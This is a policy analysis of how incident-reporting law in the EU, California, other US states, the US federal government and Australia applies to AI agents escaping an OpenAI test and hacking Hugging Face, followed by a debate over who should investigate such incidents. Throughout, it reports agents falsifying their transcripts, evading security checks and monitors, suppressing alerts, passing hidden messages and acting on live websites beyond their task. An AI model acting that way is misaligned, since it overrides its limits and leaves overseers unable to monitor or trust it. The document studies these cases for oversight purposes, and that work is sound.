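The list does not mention breaking into a company's computers. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the definition arguably would not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding.

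The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explicitly covers such breaches. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

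OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced it the next day, so its report to the Commission was well within the code's five-day limit.

A notification does not prove that the company was legally required to send it. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a German website that developers edit together, but would not say when the report arrived. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had turned the site into a message board between May and July. Four outside researchers counted 14,666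 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. It is hard to see which of the four results in the Act this led to, though it was plainly an incident in the ordinary sense.

### Where the EU's inquiry stands

The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another about training data and copyright.

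Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which summarises the Euronews report, the Commission asked the companies for more information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The request was not a formal finding that either company had broken the law.

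The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have the overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a weakness in any system that relies on companies to report themselves, because they can't report incidents they don't know about.

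The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. Its spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

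### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the exclusion leaves a gap, because the reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack.

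Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say the Act does not apply to the testing phase. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a company's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

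Regnier's reading would close an obvious gap, but the exception for real-world testing only weakly supports it. That exception seems meant for tests that a company deliberately runs in the real world, and OpenAI intended its test to stay in a sandbox. The Commission could also point out that two models took part and that CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one as unreleased. If the other was already on the EU market, the reporting duty could apply to its share of the attack, which was only about 5% of the agents involved.

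A case about risk assessment looks more promising for the Commission. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its use, and Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission then wouldn't have to prove that the attack was a "serious incident", though it would still have to deal with the exclusion for research.

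### What the AI Office can compel

The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, and it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the documents are not enough. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

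The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover is above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The Commission can also require a company to fix a problem, restrict its model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw the model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

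These powers have practical limits. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. An anonymous EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. A right to evaluate a model may be of little use if another government stops the developer from sharing it. The AI Office also has only about 125 staff for all its work.

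The AI Office has a public complaints tool, but Help Net Security reports that it does not accept complaints about a model provider's duties under Article 55. Companies that build products on the provider's model can complain about those duties through another channel, and the provider's own staff can report concerns anonymously. An organisation that an AI agent has attacked can write to the AI Office, but it has no formal route for this kind of complaint unless it also builds products on the model.

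### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

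The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

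A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Pho (2026) had reported this earlier in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The officials' conclusion is understandable, because three of the four categories require injury, death or harm from a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

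The category for deception is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents had altered records in their own transcripts, and METR and Redwood found that they had also evaded automated security checks. The exception for evaluations would not clearly apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits the deception category, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

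OpenAI could answer that the agents altered the records to fool a grader, which is not a safety control, and that nothing they did showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The dispute would then depend on how much the attack revealed about future risk, and the statute gives no method for measuring that. The state's conclusion is reasonable, but the law's wording allows others.

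OpenAI disclosed a case in October that may come closer to the deception category. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. These agents were doing internal work, so an exception for evaluations would not obviously help OpenAI. The state would still need evidence of deception and of increased catastrophic risk.

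A large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can sue to collect it, but the law gives private parties no right to sue over a missing report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state may therefore learn about a risk inside a company even if no event is reportable.

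### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work and endangered others by failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

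Because Bonta relied on general laws, he did not need to show that the attack was a critical safety incident. These laws also allow remedies beyond a penalty for a missing report. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

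If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. A court could count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements, and reach a much larger total. The orders could still matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because they could control how it runs its tests.

The figure of 80 comes from the complaint, in which Bonta writes that the company reported more than 80 occasions in testing when agents had escaped its control. He calls these "known incidents", but they are the company's own reports, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the state investigation produced a total that a duty to report only critical incidents would not have. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

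Other states have used similar powers. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents some weeks before Alabama issued its subpoena in August. A preservation demand doesn't give an attorney general immediate access to the records, but it makes deleting them riskier for the company.

### New York, Illinois and proposed changes

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that each gives developers 72 hours to report and uses essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. They add that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met that definition. The deadline, though shorter than California's, may therefore not apply to such escapes.

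New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition in June 2025. It included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have been more likely to meet that definition, because it didn't require an injury. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

An Illinois law is the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor might notice an incident that the developer has missed or misclassified.

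California may widen its definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including ways to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order does not itself change the law.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has also proposed an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI describes these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this description because the agents downloaded private code repositories. The DseWiki case might not, since the agents mainly filled a public website with messages.

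### The US federal government

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped a test. Much of what the government has done since September therefore depends on the developers' cooperation.

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model's task was to fill out a practice form, which had failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

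The Force used the word "must" but had announced no statutory deadline or penalty to back it up. A developer may still comply to protect its relationship with the government. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised internal controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary.

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is also voluntary, but its definition of a "control incident", which does not require harm, is the most relevant one. The visa applications would therefore probably qualify, even though the State Department said it had processed none of them and its systems were never compromised. The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes before restarting a system. These practices would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but no agency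 can fine a company just for ignoring them.

Federal authorities do have compulsory powers under more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is conducting an inquiry into AI developers, can demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act against a company that made misleading promises about safety, but it would have to show that the conduct broke consumer protection law, which the agencies' definition of a control incident would not determine.

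Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but individual members normally can't. So Greg Casar could press Anthropic for its logs but couldn't force the company to hand them over. A committee can publish what it learns and propose a law, but it can't fine a developer for an unsafe test.

Prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, must also prove that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that it is unclear who that would be when an agent acts by itself. Bonta's civil claims avoid much of this problem because they concern how OpenAI ran and described its tests, and do not require proof that anyone at the company meant to attack Hugging Face.

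### Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to California's complaint. Fischer and Presta identify one of the sites as a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

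Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to report certain breaches of personal information that it holds, and the rules on critical infrastructure put similar duties on the operators of affected systems. These are Australia's main notification rules, and they were not written for breaches caused by another company's AI agent. The Australian agency may have to report such a breach when the company whose agent caused it does not have to, and the agency may not know about the breach until the company tells it.

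Parliament can investigate without an AI law. A committee with the usual inquiry powers can summon witnesses and order them to produce documents, and either house of parliament can punish a refusal as contempt. The maximum fine is A$25,000 for a company and A$5,000 for an individual, and the house can also imprison an individual for up to six months. These powers work best against people and records in Australia. If the transcripts and the engineers are in San Francisco, the committee will in practice depend largely on OpenAI's cooperation.

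A committee also cannot order OpenAI to change its tests or compensate an agency, but it can publish evidence and recommend new laws. Only a regulator or a court could impose a remedy under existing law, and either would face the same problem of obtaining evidence held overseas.

### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

The same facts lead to different legal results. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code. Nobody is known to have been injured, and nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion.

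| Definition | Does the attack meet it? | Who decides? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Doubtful. The best arguments are serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and the Act may not cover the test | OpenAI first, then the AI Office and the EU courts | If it does: a report without undue delay, and a possible fine for failing to send one |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | OpenAI first, then the AI Office | A first report within five days, under a code that companies choose to sign |
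| California, "critical safety incident" | No, according to state officials, though the deception category is arguable | OpenAI first, then state officials and the courts | No duty to report on the officials' reading; otherwise 15 days and up to $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not, and neither law was in force | The developer first, then state officials and the courts | From 2027, a report within 72 hours if a similar event qualifies |
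| NIST, NSA and CISA, "control incident" | Yes | The developer | Voluntary reporting and investigation |
| Super Intelligence Force, incidents involving advanced models | Yes, if the demand had existed in July | The developer, until the Force sets up a process | A demand for immediate disclosure, with no announced legal penalty |
| Australia | No definition aimed at AI developers, and no known Australian victim | Nobody | Nothing specific to this attack |

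The argument about fundamental rights depends on what the agents took. If the private repositories contained personal data, the Commission could argue that the attack involved a breach of EU data protection law. Private code alone would not support that argument. It is also unclear whether the attack caused serious harm to property, because the Act does not say how much damage is serious or whether copying confidential files counts as damage.

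California's definition covers a narrow range of harms, but it isn't limited to released models. The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm, but the exclusion for research may put an internal model outside the law altogether. A lawyer defending OpenAI would therefore emphasize in California that there were no injuries, and in the EU that the model was unreleased.

None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI announce the breach sooner. It linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and went public on 21 July. Counted from 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, the EU code's five-day limit on 25 July, and California's 15-day limit on 4 August.

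If the same limits had run from the alert of 27 June, which OpenAI's staff traced to agents using a message board, they would have expired on 30 June, 2 July and 12 July. The two shorter ones would have expired at least a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. But what the staff found on 27 June would probably not have met any of the binding definitions, because it had not yet caused the kinds of harm they list. It would probably have met the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which came out in October and which no developer has to follow.

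## Arguments over who should have the final word

Courts and regulators can decide whether the Hugging Face attack broke a particular law, but nobody has the job of deciding why the agents attacked, what type of failure it was or how much it should worry other people. OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood have each published answers to some of these questions, and readers have to choose among those answers.

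Having the final word means that others must act on your conclusion even if they disagree with it. This is much more than a right to see the records or comment on a draft, so a company with a strong claim to take part in an investigation can still have a weak claim to decide its outcome.

### Three grounds for a claim to judge

A party can claim the right to judge an incident because it knows the system, has no stake in the result, or was harmed or put at risk. In the Hugging Face case, each reason favours a different judge.

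Knowledge favours OpenAI, which held all the transcripts and the research model behind most of the attack.

If the final judge must have no stake in the outcome, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face qualifies. The Next Web's *Hugging Face's CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to strengthen his company's defences. The request may be fair, and Delangue has chosen not to sue, but it gives Hugging Face a reason to want the attack to look serious. A court or a public investigator would be a better choice by this standard.

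If the final word should go to those who are harmed, Hugging Face has a claim to it, and so, less directly, does anyone whose systems an agent might enter next. The victim also has to make urgent decisions. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that an organisation may have to notify clients, insurers and the police before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal group, a state or a laboratory running a test. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before it learned who the intruder was.

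A developer can serve its own interests by making an incident sound alarming as well as by playing it down. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI after the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A company that sells powerful models may prefer a story about a brilliant model to one about a badly secured test.

### The developer, because it knows the most

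The argument for the developer has three premises:

1. The final word should go to whoever is most likely to get the answer right.
2. To get it right, a judge needs the model, its training history and staff who understand both.
3. Only the developer has all of these.

Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 is the best evidence for this argument. One of its experiments needed a copy of the model from midway through training, which no outsider had. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation when its own experiments contradicted it. Developers have a practical reason to find the real cause of a failure, because a company that misdiagnoses it may well repeat it in its next model.

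The best objection to giving developers the final word is that the developer, despite knowing the most, is not the most likely to be right if it wants a particular answer. Even a developer that works out the truth in private may publish something more convenient. OpenAI gave a simpler account of the agents' motive in its technical report than in its blog post of the same day, so a company's formal report does not always contain everything the company knows.

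Developers also know less than proponents of the argument assume. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Some of developers' advantage exists only because they keep the evidence to themselves. If investigators could do the work with access to the model, that is a reason to give them access.

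A developer could reply that sharing the evidence is hard because few people can interpret it, and many of them already work for AI companies. Details of training are valuable secrets, and an unreleased model that can break into companies is dangerous wherever anyone keeps a copy.

These are real difficulties, but an investigator can work on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did with a team of three. Developers also already share some sensitive information with competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is narrow, and it is unclear how the companies use it, but it suggests that they can protect secrets by agreeing on who may see them.

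The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts the general principle in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which calls for timely notification to "the right sets of actors". The disagreement is over who those actors are and whether they can demand an answer.

OpenAI tried to make the review more independent by having a board committee oversee it, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. Directors are further removed from the June decision to let the suspicious run continue than the staff who made it, but they are still responsible for the company's interests.

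A developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to let the developer explain the evidence, propose a cause and correct mistakes before an investigator publishes, but not a good enough reason to let it make the final judgment.

### A public body, because nobody should judge their own failure

The argument for a public body starts from a familiar principle of fairness:

1. Nobody should have the final word on their own failure if they stand to gain or lose from the verdict.
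2. A developer stands to gain or lose from the verdict on its model.
3. A public body can obtain the evidence without having such a stake.

As the developer, OpenAI had a clear stake in what its technical report concluded. The report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed, which The Next Web called the report's most uncomfortable part. If this was the main cause, OpenAI has to change how it trains models, which would probably cost more than fixing one test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding, but it decided how much weight to give it.

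Proposals for a public investigator predate the incidents of 2026. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. In July 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI asked the White House to investigate the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*.

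Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have made the most detailed proposal, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open investigations only when clear triggers were met and limit them to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. Arnold and Llerena also wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. This is true of the outsiders who read the agents' reasoning, but not of Hugging Face, which examined its own systems.

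The weakest premise in the case for a public body is that it would have no stake in the outcome. A government may want its own AI companies to succeed, or may have helped cause the incident, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it gave Mythos 5 internet access. Public bodies are also short of experts, and a government would have to outbid some of the world's richest companies to hire many more.

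A government can reduce the conflict of interest by separating the investigator from the agencies that promote, test, buy or regulate AI. It can reduce the shortage of experts by hiring them for a single investigation, though it would have to check whether they had recently worked for the developer or hoped to do so. Neither measure makes the investigator perfectly neutral, but a public body can publish its conflicts of interest and answer to courts and legislators, and it does not need the developer's invitation to investigate again.

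Another objection is that government is too slow. At a congressional hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). This is a good objection to detailed rules, such as rules on how to build a sandbox, but it matters less for a power to demand records, which would not go out of date when the models change.

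Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit group, told the same hearing that Congress should use existing laws. He said that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and started the runs. On his view, a court could ask whether those people had taken reasonable care. That is a sensible way to decide who should pay, but the answer would not fully explain why the model acted as it did, because Claude Sonnet 5 held back when Anthropic put it in Mythos 5's place. A court also hears only the disputes that people bring, and a settlement can end a case before anyone establishes the cause.

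### Affected organisations and the public, because they bear the risk

Delangue thinks companies should have to publish "agent traces" after an agent attack. He told CBS that these are "basically what the engineers asked the agents, and then what steps the agents took". The Next Web reports that he thinks traces would let investigators tell whether an incident came from human error, a system fault or the model itself. Other companies could also learn from the failure without repeating it.

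The argument behind his proposal can be put like this:

1. People who suffer harm or risk from a company's work should get an account they can check.
2. They can check an account of an AI incident only if they have the records behind it.
3. The developer should therefore publish the records after a serious incident and let people judge for themselves.

Under this argument, nobody would have the final word. Researchers would publish competing explanations and others would test them, as in science. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, notes that the company's own report can explain only what the company believes happened. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* says Delangue wants researchers to be able to study the behaviour in detail without relying on a summary. Public discussion has already been useful. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in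 *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, quickly identified questions that the first disclosures had left open, such as what prompts and incentives the agents had received.

Delangue's definition covers instructions and actions but not the model's reasoning. Hugging Face misjudged the agents' main motive when it could see only their actions, so a trace would have to include the reasoning too. Even then, readers would need to re-run the model to test whether its stated reasons had affected its actions.

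Security is the strongest objection to publishing everything. The traces of an attack contain working exploits, stolen credentials and details of the victim's systems. A developer can wait until the vendor has fixed the flaws and remove the dangerous parts before publishing, but the developer then decides what the public may see, so an outside body should check what was removed.

Privacy matters more for some incidents than for others. A test transcript normally contains no customer conversations, though it may contain data the agent stole. If an agent misbehaves while working for a customer, its transcript may include that person's emails, files or medical questions, which the customer never agreed to have published. In that case, the organisation the agent harmed should get the parts that concern it, and the public should get a summary that an outsider has checked against the full transcript.

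Developers also worry about trade secrets, since competitors could study the reasoning of an unreleased model or train their own models on it. But Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so this concern does not always prevent disclosure. Publishing one long transcript reveals much less than publishing 1,300.

People can misread published records. Common Dreams wrote that OpenAI's agents had hidden their behaviour from the company's human workers, although METR and Redwood had found that the agents were mainly hiding it from an automated scorer. Johnson wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked Hugging Face, although only OpenAI's had. The facts were already public in both cases. Open records let other people correct such mistakes, but a correction may reach fewer readers than the original article.

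Delangue's argument is therefore a strong case for access, but it is less useful for reaching a decision. A regulator that has to decide this week whether a developer may restart its tests can't wait for researchers to agree.

### How aviation divides the work

Aviation has faced a similar conflict for decades. When an aircraft crashes, its manufacturer knows the most about the design and has a lot to lose from the findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, uses the manufacturer's knowledge but does not let the manufacturer decide the cause.

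The NTSB invites organisations to become "parties" to an investigation if their staff, products or activities were involved and they can provide technical expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part by law. Engineers from the parties join working groups led by NTSB staff and help collect and check the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The parties may propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the board members vote on the probable cause. A party can ask the board to reconsider if it has new evidence or can show that a finding is wrong.

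The NTSB can also punish a party that tries to influence the public account of an accident. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, because Boeing had given journalists non-public details and speculated about the cause. Boeing remained a party to the investigation. METR and Redwood had no comparable power over OpenAI, which controlled their access.

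One example is the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington. The Army, the FAA and the airline were all parties, and the board heard 32 hours of testimony over three days, according to *One year later, NTSB looks to determine cause of DC midair collision* (Skores, 2026). The hearing led the FAA to admit that its control tower had not warned the jet's pilots about the helicopter. *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that when the board met to determine the cause, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, blamed inaction by government agencies and other systemic failures.

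An investigator inside the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, would have found that harder to say. Congress separated the NTSB from the department in 1975 for this kind of reason.

Federal law also bars claimants from using any part of the board's report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. Claimants can use the investigators' factual reports, but have to prove cause and fault separately. Engineers can therefore discuss possible causes with less fear that the board's conclusion will decide a lawsuit. They still have some reason to be cautious, because the facts they provide can reach the claimants' lawyers.

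Near misses go through a different system, which NASA has run since 1976 with FAA funding. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a confidential report. Analysts, who may call the person with questions, remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.

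NASA's role matters because NASA cannot take away a pilot's licence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main questions in designing such a system. People tend to be more candid with an agency that cannot punish them, but such an agency also cannot order anyone to fix the problem.

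Aviation also shows that reports are useless if nobody acts on them. The NTSB found thousands of earlier cases of planes and helicopters coming unsafely close to each other near the same airport. Homendy criticised whole organisations for failing to act on "readily available data".

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a plane crash, an AI incident may stay hidden in a developer's logs for months. An investigator who waits for a visible disaster will miss most of the cases that matter, so AI oversight needs a duty to search for and report incidents as well as a power to investigate them.

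Aviation investigators also have far fewer cases to handle. The NTSB handles well over a thousand US aviation accidents and incidents a year, most of them with a small team. If AI developers really have tens of thousands of problematic events to examine, a public body could fully investigate only a tiny share, and its rules for choosing cases would largely determine what the public learned.

The NTSB also benefits because the parties to its investigations often disagree. An airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union may each want the blame to fall elsewhere, and each has experts who can challenge the others. In many AI incidents, the developer is the only participant who understands the model. Hugging Face could dispute the account of what happened on its systems, but it knew nothing about how OpenAI had trained the agents. An AI investigator would need its own technical staff, or experts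 from universities and other companies, to challenge the developer.

NTSB recommendations also depend on the FAA, which can require airlines and manufacturers to make changes. No US agency has similar authority over how developers build and test AI models. If an AI board had no enforcement power, like the NTSB, and no regulator could act on its recommendations, developers could ignore them.

NASA's aviation reporting system would also need changes to work for AI. Pilots report partly because doing so can protect their licences, but AI researchers have no such licence. They are more likely to fear being dismissed or accused of breaking a confidentiality agreement, so they would need protection from their employer.

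AI failures are easier to investigate than plane crashes in one respect, because an investigator can return a model to any point in its transcript and run it again hundreds of times, which is impossible with a pilot. Rerunning the model requires the developer to preserve it and let the investigator use it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI made seven recommendations in September for improving the rules on incident reporting in US states and the EU:

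1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
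7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Reporting near misses and internal incidents would close the most obvious gaps. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, and the behaviour that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June might have counted as a near miss. The main danger is that an agency receiving thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report periodically and combine and anonymise some of their reports. Only the most severe cases would need a fast response, and a company dealing with one could send a short notice first and the details later. Sending the notice first would also address the complaint that reporting distracts staff from stopping the incident.

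An independent investigation resolves the objection that a developer should not judge itself, but only if the developer does not also decide which incidents are "sufficiently serious" to investigate. The triggers for an investigation should be facts that are hard to dispute, such as an agent running code on an outsider's system or staff finding that agents have disabled a monitor. The affected organisation should also be able to request an investigation. Expertise is scarce, which is a reason to keep the number of investigations small, and a few thorough ones would probably reveal more than many hurried ones.

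Data preservation is the easiest recommendation to defend, because keeping a record does not reveal it to competitors or criminals, and whoever judges a failure can do little without one. Preservation can conflict with privacy if a developer has promised to delete customers' conversations, so a rule requiring it should allow longer storage only for runs connected to an incident and should limit who can open those records. The rule also needs to require developers to keep the model in a form that investigators can run, which METR and Redwood did not have.

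Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it. But an agent that can falsify its own tool records might also remove a label that identifies it, so the identifying information should come from infrastructure outside its control.

Safe harbours are meant to address the fear that investigations will make developers less candid. California's lawsuit shows why that fear is reasonable. The state's complaint relies on OpenAI's own count of the times the company lost control of agents, so another developer might decide it is safer not to count. Arnold and Llerena also point out that while reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that disclose more face greater scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

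If a safe harbour protected a company from every claim about an incident it reported, Hugging Face could lose its right to compensation because OpenAI had filed a report. A better version would follow the NTSB's example by keeping the report itself out of damages suits, while leaving the victim free to prove its case with logs and other evidence. It could also reduce regulatory penalties for prompt reporting, but it should not protect a company that hides facts or reports them falsely. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, combines legal protection for taking part with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

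A safe harbour could still go wrong if companies report incidents early mainly to gain protection, including incidents that outsiders were about to reveal. This is a good reason to run a pilot first, as GovAI recommends, to see whether developers report incidents that would otherwise have stayed secret.

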